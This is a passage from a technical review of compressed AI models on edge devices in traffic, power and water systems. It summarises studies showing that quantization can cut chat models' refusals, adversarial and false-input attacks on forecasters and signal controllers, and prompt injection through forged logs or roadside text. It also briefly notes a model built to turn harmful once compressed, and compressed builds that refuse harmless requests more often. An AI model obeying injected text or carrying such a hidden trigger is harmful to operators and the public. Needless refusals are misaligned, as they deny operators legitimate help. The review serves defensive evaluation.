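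Every build did the same ordinary tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, and received the same harmful requests. Kadadekar flagged a build if its quality score fell no more than 2 percentage points below the baseline while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this rule, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
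|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The quality score in the table measures how closely a reply matches a reference text, so a higher score does not mean the model improved in general. A developer who looked only at this score would have approved most of these builds.

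Seven of the ten are AWQ or GPTQ builds, although the study included only 11 of these. Two others, both of a small Qwen model, lost quality and also refused less often, and an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The remaining three in the table use about 2 or 3 bits per weight. In the llama.cpp formats from Q4_K_M upwards, the refusal rate never changed by more than 3 points.

The last figure comes from an AI judge that read each reply and decided whether it was a refusal, whereas the figures in the table appear to come from matching the wording of the replies. The two measures differed by 65 points on Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, so no single refusal rate is very reliable. The main finding holds under both measures, because the judge also found falls or rises of up to 57 points in AWQ builds and 51 in GPTQ builds. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the replies it relabelled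 and did not change the status of any of the ten builds. The small changes in Q4_K_M don't guarantee that a build is safe, since one of the six Q4_K_M builds still failed the study's full set of checks.

Kadadekar found no quality score that a developer could rely on to judge safety. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. Each correlation rests on only a few builds, so its size means little, but there is no sign of a quality threshold that works across models.

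The wording of a model's refusals may offer an easier way to spot the damage. The damaged builds tended to lose their stock opening phrases and refuse in longer, more varied wording. An index of these changes flagged all ten for further testing and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. However, the index was tuned on those same builds, and Kadadekar says it would need recalibrating for any other set.

### The pattern of the rounding error

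Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked why studies of this kind disagree. 4-bit quantization changes billions of weights slightly. Any change of that size might disturb a model's refusals, or the effect might depend on the exact pattern of those changes.

To separate these explanations, Kaya made model copies with artificial errors of the same size as the real ones. In the earlier example, quantization changes a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, an error of −0.02. A "mirror" copy reverses the error, so the weight becomes 0.14. A shuffled copy exchanges errors among the weights in a group, so the same weight might receive a neighbour's error of −0.01 and become 0.11. A third kind of copy replaces the real errors with random noise.

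The study tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights in two settings. In the first, a copy of the model that had been altered to stop it refusing wrote a compliant reply to a harmful request, and Kaya had each build continue from the opening words of that reply. In the second, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

Kaya also tested 8-bit builds, which are so close to the originals that they should behave almost identically, but the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts in the first setting. Roughly as many replies switched from refusing to complying as from complying to refusing, so the overall rates hardly moved. A single prompt that the original refused and a compressed model answers is therefore very weak evidence of damage.

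At 4 bits, two of the three models did change, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of the forced replies, up from 18.0%. Kaya also read a sample of the replies without knowing which build wrote them and found a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, though with a wide margin of uncertainty (6 to 33 points). Llama-3.2-3B showed no change on the forced replies, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10.3 percentage points. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

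The compressed Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so despite the apparent improvement it had not become better at recognising harm. Unneeded refusals could be dangerous in a control room, where an operator's urgent question about how to override a pump's interlock would resemble sabotage.

The artificial errors mostly did not reproduce these changes. Across six random copies of each model, the average change was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror copies moved in the opposite direction to the real builds, by 3.0 and 3.7 points, although neither result was significant on its own. When Kaya halved or doubled the real error, the behaviour changed nearly in proportion. These results are good evidence that the pattern of the error matters, not only its size. The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B, where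 the three shuffled copies averaged about half of the real change.

Halving the error in Llama-3.2-3B barely changed its predictions on ordinary text, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. A standard check of how well the model predicts text would probably have missed this drop.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Kadadekar found large falls in refusals, while Kaya found smaller changes in both directions. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the particular rounding error, because the studies tested different builds. Both studies found little change in Q4_K_M builds. Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-3B used the same 5 bits per weight as a round-to-nearest build that became more compliant, so the number of bits cannot explain the difference between them.

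Llama 3.2 3B appears in both studies. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's GPTQ build on plain harmful requests was 20.9 points lower. Kaya's GPTQ build, made with different software, had a 5.2-point lower compliance rate on jailbreak prompts. Both the prompts and the builds differed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in results. But a buyer who knew only that a vendor had used "Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ, 4-bit" could not have predicted either result.

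Neither study found a measurement inside the model that reliably identifies the bad builds. Kadadekar found that the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This fits the hypothesis that safety suffers first, but it was equally true of builds that behaved well. Kaya measured a direction in the models' internal states that other researchers have linked to refusal. Quantization moved the models along that direction, including builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

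So an operator has to test the exact build that will go into the cabinet. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit build changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. A 7-billion-weight model at 8 bits nearly fills the memory of an 8 GB board, so the operator may have to choose between a small model at 8 bits and a more capable one at 4.

Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and report that quantization did more damage outside English. A test in English would therefore be a poor guide for a traffic department in Seoul, which is another reason to test locally.

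An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well until someone compresses it, then produces harmful output.

### Pruned models

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested pruning and quantization on the same six models. They gave each version 100 harmful requests and counted how often the compressed versions' decisions to refuse or comply differed from the original's. They also counted lost refusals, when the original refused and the compressed version did not.

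They conclude that compression systematically degrades a model's safeguards. Their counts suggest a more mixed result, because compressed models also gained some refusals. The table shows the refusals gained after 4-bit quantization and after pruning 20% of the weights, calculated by subtracting the lost refusals from all the changed decisions.

| Model | 4-bit: refusals lost | 4-bit: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
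|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Total of 600 | 34 | 46 | 44 | 40 |

After pruning, the models stopped refusing 44 requests and started refusing 40 others. After 4-bit quantization, they gained more refusals than they lost. Some of these changes are probably the same switching in both directions that Kaya saw in 8-bit builds. Lost refusals still matter, since a new refusal elsewhere does not cancel out a newly answered harmful request. But the counts give little support to the claim that pruning removes safety in particular.

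The scoring was also crude, because a reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of a few words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". A reply that gave harmful instructions and called them dangerous would therefore have counted as a refusal. Li and colleagues measured changed decisions, lost refusals and the model's uncertainty, but not whether the pruned models still performed well on ordinary tasks. The results suggest that small models are less stable, although Gemma 2 2B was among the most stable of the six and the much larger Mistral 7B was not.

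### Repairing a compressed model

Developers can try to restore refusals that a model loses when it is compressed. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first find the weights that matter most for safety. They score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's answers to a sample of prompts. In the simplest version of the repair, they keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and reduce the rest to 4.

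Researchers tested a safety repair on a quantized Llama-2-7B under altered sampling settings, which make a model choose its words more randomly and can weaken its refusals. In one such setting, harmful requests succeeded 25.1% of the time against the original model, 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ quantization, and 25.0% after quantization with the repair. The repaired and unrepaired builds had nearly the same scores for general ability. The paper also reports a 0.3% success rate for the original model, but that was under normal settings, so comparing it with 42.4% would greatly exaggerate the effect of quantization.

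Wee and colleagues object that keeping weights at 16 bits uses up memory. By default, the Q-resafe experiments treat 60% of the weights as critical. If this test did the same, the model averaged 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights would then need 9.8 GB and no longer fit on the board it was compressed for.

Another version of Q-resafe avoids this by retraining the selected weights and storing the result at low precision. The retraining uses the original model's replies as good examples and the compressed model's as bad ones. In one test, this lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of graphics processor time. The evidence for both versions comes from two older models with about 7 billion weights each, while most edge devices would run newer or smaller models.

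*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a model can stop refusing harmful requests after it is fine-tuned on new data, as a water company might do with its maintenance reports. The method adjusts the quantization settings so that the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests become distinct again. In a test where 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it reduced a score for harmful replies from 44.2 to 8.7, while accuracy on the task fell by only half a point. The models had at most 9 billion weights, and the builds used 8 bits by default, so the result is weak evidence about 4-bit builds.

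Both methods aim to restore the refusals of an earlier, safer version of the model. If that version already made unsafe proposals to a pump controller, restoring its behaviour would bring those proposals back too.

### Chat refusals and operating limits

The harmful requests in these tests resemble an example from Li and colleagues, a request to write a phishing email to a bank's customers. A model in a pumping station could also receive a harmful request, if an intruder told it to close the wrong valve, and training to refuse might then help. But most dangerous outputs would be mistakes in answering ordinary requests, which the model has no reason to refuse. A model that proposes a voltage above the permitted maximum, for example, has usually made such a mistake. A time-series foundation model only produces numbers, so it has no refusal behavior that compression could weaken.

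Keeping to an operating limit takes some abilities that refusing a request does not. Developers train models to refuse, but the limit for a particular tank or junction is usually given in the model's input, so the model has to read it, apply it to the right quantity and get the arithmetic right. Compression might damage these abilities more or less than it damages refusals. The chat studies cannot show which, but they give a good reason not to infer the answer from an average quality score.

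Researchers already have ways to measure obedience to limits. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) checks a language model's proposed settings for a power grid against conditions of this kind:

lowest permitted voltage ≤ proposed voltage ≤ highest permitted voltage

lowest generator output ≤ proposed output ≤ highest generator output

√(ΔP² + ΔQ²) ≤ tolerance

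In the last line, ΔP and ΔQ are the imbalances in real and reactive power at a point in the grid. The overall score is the percentage of all individual checks that the proposals pass. This is too lenient a measure of safety, because proposals that fail one check in a thousand would still score 99.9%, even if that failure is a dangerous voltage.

Language models can do badly on such tests for reasons unrelated to compression. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a model without special training proposed actions that failed a power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios. This calculation tests whether the grid could physically operate as proposed. Training on examples reduced the failures to a small fraction, but a conventional neural network had the fewest. If an operator compressed the original model and found that it performed no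 worse, it would still be unfit for the job.

The nearest physical measurement of a compressed model comes from robotics. *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025) tested a small learned controller for a four-legged robot after storing its weights in 8 bits, a quarter of their former size. The paper reports that the controller still kept within millimetres per second of the commanded speeds. The smaller controller could update ten times as often, and these frequent corrections kept rounding errors from building up. A pump controller that keeps measuring the water level might benefit in the same way. But this was a small network trained for one task, at 8 bits, and a language model that takes seconds to answer can't correct itself nearly so often.

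The rounding errors from compression might also have their largest effect on rare events, which are the inputs that matter most to an operator. Methods that use sample data adjust the compressed model to whatever the sample contains. Wee and colleagues, for example, used 128 samples of Wikipedia text. Text of this kind is a common choice, and it is unlikely to include many examples of events such as burst water mains. This is only a hypothesis, and none of the compression studies above measured accuracy on rare operating events.

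Tests of grid models can easily leave out faults and outages. *Towards Efficient Edge AI for Power Flow in Renewable-Rich Grids* (2026) describes a model for an edge device that calculates voltages and power flows, but its data cover only normal operation. Even so, the model's largest voltage error occurred where a generating unit had reached the limit of its ability to support the voltage, which is where the grid had the least margin for error. Compression did not cause this error.

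A direct comparison between an original model and the exact build meant for the device is still missing. Testers would give both the same readings from a simulated pumping station, feeder or junction and count every proposal outside the permitted limits. They would also test an 8-bit build to see how much the count varies when compression does no real damage to the model. They would have to report results for normal and rare conditions separately.

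Such a test needs far more cases than the 100 requests that Li and colleagues used. If a model makes no violations in n independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 100 trials without a violation, the rate could therefore still be about 3%, and lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials. A junction with a 90-second signal cycle has 960 cycles a day, so a rate of one in a thousand would mean about one violation a day at every junction. Burst mains and failed detectors would need a few thousand simulated cases of their own, because a sample of ordinary days would contain almost none.

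## Can false or altered inputs steer the model?

In digital tests, tailored changes to past readings can multiply a forecasting model's error, and false vehicle reports can reduce green time for other drivers. All of these tests assume that the attacker can already change the model's inputs. It is less clear whether a foundation model is easier to steer than the conventional controller beside it, because false readings also cause errors in controllers that follow fixed rules.

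### Tailored changes, false readings and hidden instructions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. The attacker replaces the true input x with x + δ, where no part of δ may exceed a set limit. The limit keeps the altered input plausible. For example, a meter reading of 101 kW instead of 99 is unlikely to raise suspicion. Such small changes can still cause errors because the attacker tailors their pattern to one model, and often to one particular input.

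An attacker who sends a plainly false reading doesn't have to tailor it to the model, and only has to know roughly how the equipment will respond. For example, someone who controls a flow meter's data link can report zero flow, and someone with a roadside transmitter can report a queue on an empty road.

Hidden instructions can steer models that read language, an attack known as prompt injection. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes it as malicious text that tricks a model into overriding its original task. A language model receives the operator's instructions and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat a sentence in a maintenance log as an order. A time-series foundation model reads only numbers, so it has no instructions to override.

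### How small changes add up

A linear forecaster shows why tailored changes do more damage than ordinary errors. It multiplies each past reading by a fixed weight and adds the results:

forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each reading by at most e. To push the forecast up, the attacker raises every reading that has a positive weight and lowers every reading that has a negative one. All the changes then push the same way:

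largest change in forecast = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Say demand has been steady at 100 kW and the weights add up to 1, so the forecast is also 100 kW. Some weights are negative, so their absolute values can add up to more than 1, for example 3. Changing each reading by 2%, or 2 kW, can then move the forecast by 2 × 3 = 6 kW, or 6%.

Ordinary errors change the forecast less than deliberate ones of the same size. A meter that always reads 2% high raises the forecast by only 2%, because the weights add up to 1. Random errors of 2 kW in either direction mostly cancel. With 100 readings whose weights are all 0.03 in absolute value, such errors typically shift the forecast by 2 × 0.03 × √100 = 0.6 kW. An engineer who tested this forecaster with random noise would underestimate the possible damage by a factor of ten.

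For very small changes to its inputs, a deep model behaves almost like a linear one. Its gradient, which measures how strongly the forecast responds to each reading, takes the place of the linear model's fixed weights. An attacker who has the model can calculate the gradient, move each reading slightly in the harmful direction, and repeat until the changes reach the limit. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the same directions by altering readings and watching the forecast.

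A deep model's gradient differs from one input to the next, so engineers cannot add up one set of weights to find the worst case for every day of the year, as they could with a linear model. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, since a better search might find a more harmful change to the input.

### Attacks on electricity forecasts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six time-series foundation models in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, using eight datasets that included electricity demand, solar output and readings from road sensors in Seattle. In the main tests, each model received 128 past values, and the attacks changed between a quarter and all of them, starting with the most recent.

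The changes in the paper's main comparison were not always small, although it describes even minimal changes as harmful. The limit on the change to each value ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input. For a series scaled to a variance of one, that is a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one. If a feeder's demand typically differs from its average by 20 kW, an attacker could alter each reading by up to 5 kW under the lowest limit and up to 20 kW under the highest.

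The table shows the average rise in forecasting error across all limits tested. "Queries only" means the attacker could see the model's forecasts but not its weights. A dash marks two models that convert their inputs into discrete steps, which hinders gradient-based attacks.

| Model | Electricity, queries only | Road sensors, queries only | Electricity, weights known | Road sensors, weights known |
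|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | +145% | +96% | +2,725% | +2,745% |
| TabPFN-TS | +53% | +84% | – | – |
| TimeMoE | +37% | +39% | +19% | +25% |
| Moirai | +6% | +44% | +31% | +161% |
| Chronos | +5% | +15% | – | – |
| UniTS | 0% | +1% | +18% | +34% |

The damage an attack does depends heavily on the model. An attacker who could only query UniTS barely affected it, while one who had the weights of TimesFM raised its error to about 28 times the normal level. TimeMoE did worse against the query-only attacker than against the one with its weights, which suggests that its design obscures the gradient without making the forecasts much steadier.

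Zhang and colleagues could also choose the direction of the error. They made forecasts drift, shrink or reverse their trend, and found it easier to change a forecast's overall shape than its values at a few chosen hours. A forecast that is too low all evening might be worse for a home battery than an erratic one, because the scheduling program would store too little energy and nothing in the forecast would look odd.

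Two of their findings mildly favour edge devices, whose limited hardware suits small models and short inputs. First, larger models tended to be more vulnerable when the attacker had the weights, although the 200-million-weight version of TimesFM did worse than the 500-million one. When the attacker could only query the model, its size made no consistent difference. Second, longer inputs made attacks more damaging. With half the values altered, extending the input from 128 to 512 values raised the error more than sevenfold.

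Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, found smaller effects when they attacked three forecasting models on hourly energy data. For regional demand in northern Illinois, an attacker who could only query TimesFM raised its average error by 65%, from 0.257 to 0.425 on a standardised scale. An attacker who had the model's weights raised it to 0.665, about 2.6 times the normal level. They used the 500-million-weight version and a different limit, so the 28-fold increase is not typical even of TimesFM.

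Ma and colleagues note that running a model locally can expose its weights completely. A cloud service hides the weights but still returns forecasts, and Ma and colleagues attacked the commercial model TimeGPT through an ordinary subscription that cost $99 a month for 10,000 queries. If the operator uses a public model, an attacker can download the same weights whether the operator runs it on a device or in the cloud. Running a model on edge devices adds the most risk when the operator has adapted it privately and someone copies it from a device.

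All of these attacks were digital, and they assumed unusually good access to the data, since the researchers altered a stored series after seeing all of it. An attacker who controls a single meter would have to choose each false reading without knowing the true readings that follow. To change a quarter of 128 hourly values, they would have to falsify readings for 32 hours. An attacker with access to the computer that assembles the readings can alter the whole series at once, which is much closer to what the studies tested.

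Altering a few meters has less effect on a forecast that combines readings from many. If an attacker controls 1% of the meters in a district, each with an equal share of demand, and changes their readings by 10%, the district's total reported demand changes by only 0.1%. But a forecast made inside a household's own meter may depend entirely on that meter's readings, so an attacker who alters them has more control over the forecast, though it covers only one household.

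Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, describe how altered meter readings could disrupt electricity trading and supply. The readings distort the demand forecast at a local control centre, which sends it to a virtual power plant, a business that trades the combined output of many small generators and batteries. The business could then buy or sell the wrong amount of electricity, or customers could be cut off unnecessarily. The researchers measured the errors in the readings and forecasts, but they argued for the effect on the market without measuring it.

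### False vehicle reports at a junction

Connected vehicles can report their positions to a signal controller by radio, and someone might falsify these reports too. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, tested this in a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. They attacked a reinforcement-learning controller, which is a small neural network trained by trial and error to reduce queues, not a foundation model.

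Every ten seconds, the controller read the queue length and the longest wait in eight lanes and chose one of eight signal phases. The attacker controlled the reports for one approach to the junction, but could only add vehicles to them. The attacker could see that approach and the current signal phase, but not the other roads or the controller's weights. They used these observations to train a rough copy of the controller, which matched the original's choices 79% of the time, and then used the copy to choose the false reports.

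The table gives the average wait at the junction, which was 5.3 seconds without an attack.

| False reports | Up to 10 extra vehicles per lane | Up to 20 extra vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of extra vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Chosen with the copied controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the largest number allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The crude false input did at least as much damage as the tailored one. The attacker could only exaggerate, so the harmful direction was obvious and studying the controller offered little benefit. In a separate comparison with ten vehicles, even an attacker with the controller's weights caused only slightly more delay than one with the copy (17.0 seconds versus 16.4).

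The attack mainly delayed other drivers. With ten extra vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, because the controller gave more green time to the road that appeared busiest.

The attack caused delay, but it could not give conflicting roads a green light at the same time, because none of the eight phases allows that. Even under attack, the controller produced a shorter average wait than a fixed signal plan, which ignores all reports and averaged 38.9 seconds. A city that switched to this plan to avoid false reports would therefore have had longer average waits every day than the attack caused. However, drivers on one side road may have waited much longer than the average, and a different plan might have performed better.

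Saleh and colleagues tested one junction and did not break into any real equipment. They assume the attacker has taken over a device that reports for the whole approach, or can send messages under several false identities. They do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could make itself appear to be twenty.

### A language model that reads numbers

Wang and Liu tested a foundation model on a related task, though their model is meant for cars rather than signal cabinets. They trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on recordings of German motorway traffic. The model received a written description of a vehicle and those around it, then predicted the vehicle's path over the next four seconds and whether it would change lane.

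The attacker could change one number about one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed, by up to 10%. These changes raised the average error in the predicted position after four seconds from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The score for predicting lane changes, which combines missed changes and false alarms, fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, much as in the linear example.

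A smaller version of the model, with 7 billion weights instead of 13 billion, was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it. Its position error hardly changed and its lane-change score fell from 87 to 80, so the two models were almost equally accurate under attack. Training the larger model to explain its reasoning before answering also helped. Its score then fell only from 95 to 88, though generating the explanation would take extra time and energy on an edge device.

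The attack was digital and required access to the model's outputs but not its weights. The settings imply up to about 50 trial queries for each traffic scene. The search also appears to have scored each change by comparing the prediction with the vehicle's true path, which a real attacker would not know yet. An attacker on a motorway would have to finish the search before the traffic changed, while one targeting a forecast of hourly electricity demand would have far more time.

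These comparisons of larger and smaller models vary the number of weights, not the number of bits in each weight, so they do not test Huang and colleagues' claim that compression makes such attacks easier.

### Instructions in front of a camera

The altered inputs in the studies above were all numbers. An attacker may be able to feed instructions to a vision-language model without access to any data link, because the camera photographs whatever is in front of it. In principle, an attacker could write an instruction to report an accident on a sign or the side of a lorry. The attacker would need a place in the camera's view and a rough idea of the model's job.

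Most of the documented roadside models only report to people, which limits the direct harm from a false report. Intel's application can also send its reports to a route-planning agent. Its fixed answer format would not stop a false report, because "accident: yes" is a valid entry whether or not it is true.

Wang and Liu mention earlier research in which misleading text in images affected vision-language models for self-driving cars. This makes a similar attack on roadside systems plausible, but it doesn't show how often such text would work from a camera several metres above the road, at night or in rain. A useful test would place printed text in front of a real roadside camera and run the exact compressed model used in the cabinet. It would also include harmless signs and advertisements to measure how often ordinary text misleads the model.

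Models in control rooms also read text. Shi and colleagues propose a language model that checks equipment logs from a virtual power plant for signs of an attack. In a simulated power grid, it detected 77.78% of the attacks. They note that an attacker might forge logs. A forged entry could contain an instruction to the model. They limit the possible damage by not letting the model operate equipment. It can only report what it finds, and a person has to confirm its conclusions.

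### Detecting and repairing altered inputs

Operators can check a forecast by repeating it on different parts of the same data. The detector by Ma and colleagues can, for example, give the model only the odd-numbered readings and then only the even-numbered ones. If the data is unaltered, the two forecasts should have a similar shape. Attackers usually fit their changes to the full series, so forecasts from parts of an altered series tend to disagree.

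Setting the detector's alarm threshold requires only unaltered data and no advance knowledge of the attack. Across three models and three energy datasets, the detector missed 0% to 8.7% of altered inputs in the main tests and raised false alarms on 0% to 7.2% of unaltered ones. It also caught 99% of attacks that changed only 40% of the readings.

Even low false-alarm rates like these would produce many alarms across a large number of devices. With TimesFM and the Illinois data, the false-alarm rate was 3.9%. At that rate, a device that made one forecast an hour would raise about one false alarm a day, and a thousand such devices would raise more than 900. Operators could not investigate each one, so the devices would need to respond automatically.

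The method would probably also miss a simple falsification, such as raising every reading by 20%. The odd and even readings would still be consistent with each other, and the standard version of the detector compares the shapes of the forecasts and ignores their overall level. Catching this needs outside evidence, such as a second meter on the same line.

Shi and colleagues also try to repair the data. Their detector combines six small models, each using a different kind of evidence, with a seventh that makes the decision. When it rejects a series of readings, the software finds a similar genuine series from the same customer's past and uses it to guide the smoothing of the suspicious readings, without substituting the old data for the new. If no past series is similar enough, the software makes a simple forecast from recent values.

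The best version of the detector scored above 0.91 out of 1 on every test, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. The detector was trained on labelled examples of attacks, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The repair reduced the distortion of the readings by 35% to 83% but left a lot of error. A distortion score of 1 is as bad as replacing every reading with the average. For one attack on the Illinois data, the repair lowered the score from 2.42 to 1.58. The forecast error caused by the attack fell by only about 10% with TimesFM, but by half with another model, TimeLLM.

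Repair worked worst in unusual conditions. In tests on rare events, the software found a suitable past series for only 55% of the rejected inputs, and 9.7% of the repairs made the forecast worse, compared with 94% and 2.1% in normal seasonal conditions. Repair is therefore least reliable during a heatwave or a storm, when genuine readings may also look suspicious.

Shi and colleagues place the detector and the repair software at a local control centre because smart meters have too little computing power. This would protect a forecast made at the centre, but not one made inside a meter unless the meter could also run the software.

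*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes camera defences from a European project on edge devices with little memory and computing power. One compares two analyses of the same image and flags any object that only one of them finds. Another uses an infrared camera when the ordinary image is unreliable. The project mainly concerns vehicles and drones, and a roadside cabinet with a single ordinary camera could not use the infrared defence.

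### Recovering lost traffic data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, developed a similar repair for traffic signals. Their software reconstructs the traffic state from damaged or incomplete sensor data and passes the result to the existing controller. It relies on a separate detector to find the problem first. The main tests were simulations based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. They used reinforcement-learning controllers and conventional rules, but no foundation models.

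With some sensors disabled, average travel time was 12.75% lower with the repair software than with an earlier defence. The paper also reports a 6.77% reduction under noise and deliberate attacks, apparently compared with the same defence and not with an unprotected controller. However, for a rule-based controller under strong random noise in one Jinan dataset, the software increased the average journey from 307 to 321 seconds.

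This project came closest to a physical test. Li and colleagues connected roadside radars, a small roadside computer, a server and a commercial signal controller at a real junction and ran them for just over nine hours. The system recommended no phase outside the signal plan. They did not attack or disable the live sensors. Instead, they tested sensor failure by removing half the channels from an hour of recorded measurements. The repair software ran on a powerful graphics processor in the server, so the test does not show that it would run on hardware small enough for a roadside cabinet.

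### Fixed rules can be fooled too

False inputs can also mislead conventional controllers. A pump controller set to start the pump when the tank level falls below two metres will start it if the sensor falsely reports 1.8. If the reading stays there, the controller will keep pumping after the tank is full unless a separate switch stops it. An attacker who can set the reading to any value doesn't need to study a foundation model to cause this.

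The Cologne junction supports this objection, because the crudest false input was the most effective. The simulations by Li and colleagues also support it. They included MaxPressure, a rule that compares queues and gives green where it relieves the most pressure. The table shows average journey times in one of the Jinan datasets without any repair. CoLight and MPLight are reinforcement-learning controllers, and the fixed plan ignores the sensors.

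| Controller | Strong random noise | Sensors lost on one side of the junctions | Sensors lost on two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 428 s | 428 s | 428 s |
| MaxPressure | 321 s | 352 s | 1,060 s |
| CoLight | 497 s | 343 s | 699 s |
| MPLight | 435 s | 552 s | 1,046 s |

When half the sensors failed, MaxPressure, the conventional rule, did as badly as the worse of the two learned controllers, but with random noise it did much better than both. Results under noise were similar in the other Jinan and Hangzhou data, where MaxPressure had the shortest journeys in three of four datasets and was within a second of the best in the fourth. These results suggest that fixed rules can be steadier than learned controllers when readings are slightly wrong, but offer little protection when readings are missing.

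The objection is weaker once an operator rejects implausible values. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a queue could have grown as fast as reported. An attacker then has to keep each false value close to the true one, so the controller's sensitivity matters more. If a tank's level sensor is wrong by 2%, the pump starts when the water is about 4 centimetres above or below the intended level. The same 2% error put the linear forecaster's output off by 6%, and several of the foundation models were probably more sensitive.

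Linear forecasters, which are conventional tools, can also amplify changes to their inputs, so amplification alone does not distinguish foundation models. Engineers can calculate a linear forecaster's worst-case response from its weights and set limits accordingly, but they can't do this in the same way for a deep model. Language models are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in their inputs, a risk that conventional pump rules don't have because they don't process text.

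None of the attack studies above covers a water system or gives the same altered readings to a foundation model, a small forecaster and a fixed rule. A simulated pumping station would be a good place to start, because any change in the tank's volume has to match the difference between inflow and outflow. Testers could alter the level and flow readings by amounts that pass this check, let each controller run the pumps for several days, and record how often the tank overflowed or ran dry. Testing a single decision would not be enough, because each decision affects later readings.

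## Do large pretrained models hold up when conditions change?

General forecasting models perform well in places with little local data. When an operator has at least a year of its own data, their advantage over small local models shrinks or disappears, and they can fail on ordinary changes in demand, such as those on a Saturday. In simulations, models that interpret camera images have helped ambulances get through junctions, but the evidence on fog is poor. The main studies below appear to have used uncompressed models, so they are only indirect evidence about the compressed versions that would run on edge devices.

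### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Distribution drift covers two problems that need different remedies. In the first, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the inputs still imply the same outcomes. For example, fog alters the picture from a traffic camera, but a stalled lorry still blocks the lane. In the second, the inputs look normal but now imply a different outcome, which means a change in P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given input x.

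| Sector | The inputs change | What the inputs imply changes |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Fog covers the road, or a contractor turns the camera | Roadworks block a lane, so a green light no longer clears its queue |
| Energy | A technician recalibrates a temperature sensor | Households install solar panels, so a hot, sunny noon brings less demand on the grid |
| Water | A new flow meter reads 3% higher than the old one | A factory closes, so a weekday morning no longer brings high demand |

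Suppose the homes on one feeder use 500 kW at noon on a clear, 30-degree day. Residents then install solar panels that produce 150 kW in such weather, so the substation supplies only 350 kW. A forecasting model that learned the old relation between weather and load still predicts 500 kW, which is 43% too high. A monitor that checks only the weather data does not detect the error, because clear, hot days are as common as before.

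Conditions can also change suddenly. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) describes how the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted demand patterns and made forecasting harder for models trained on earlier data.

### Rare events at a junction

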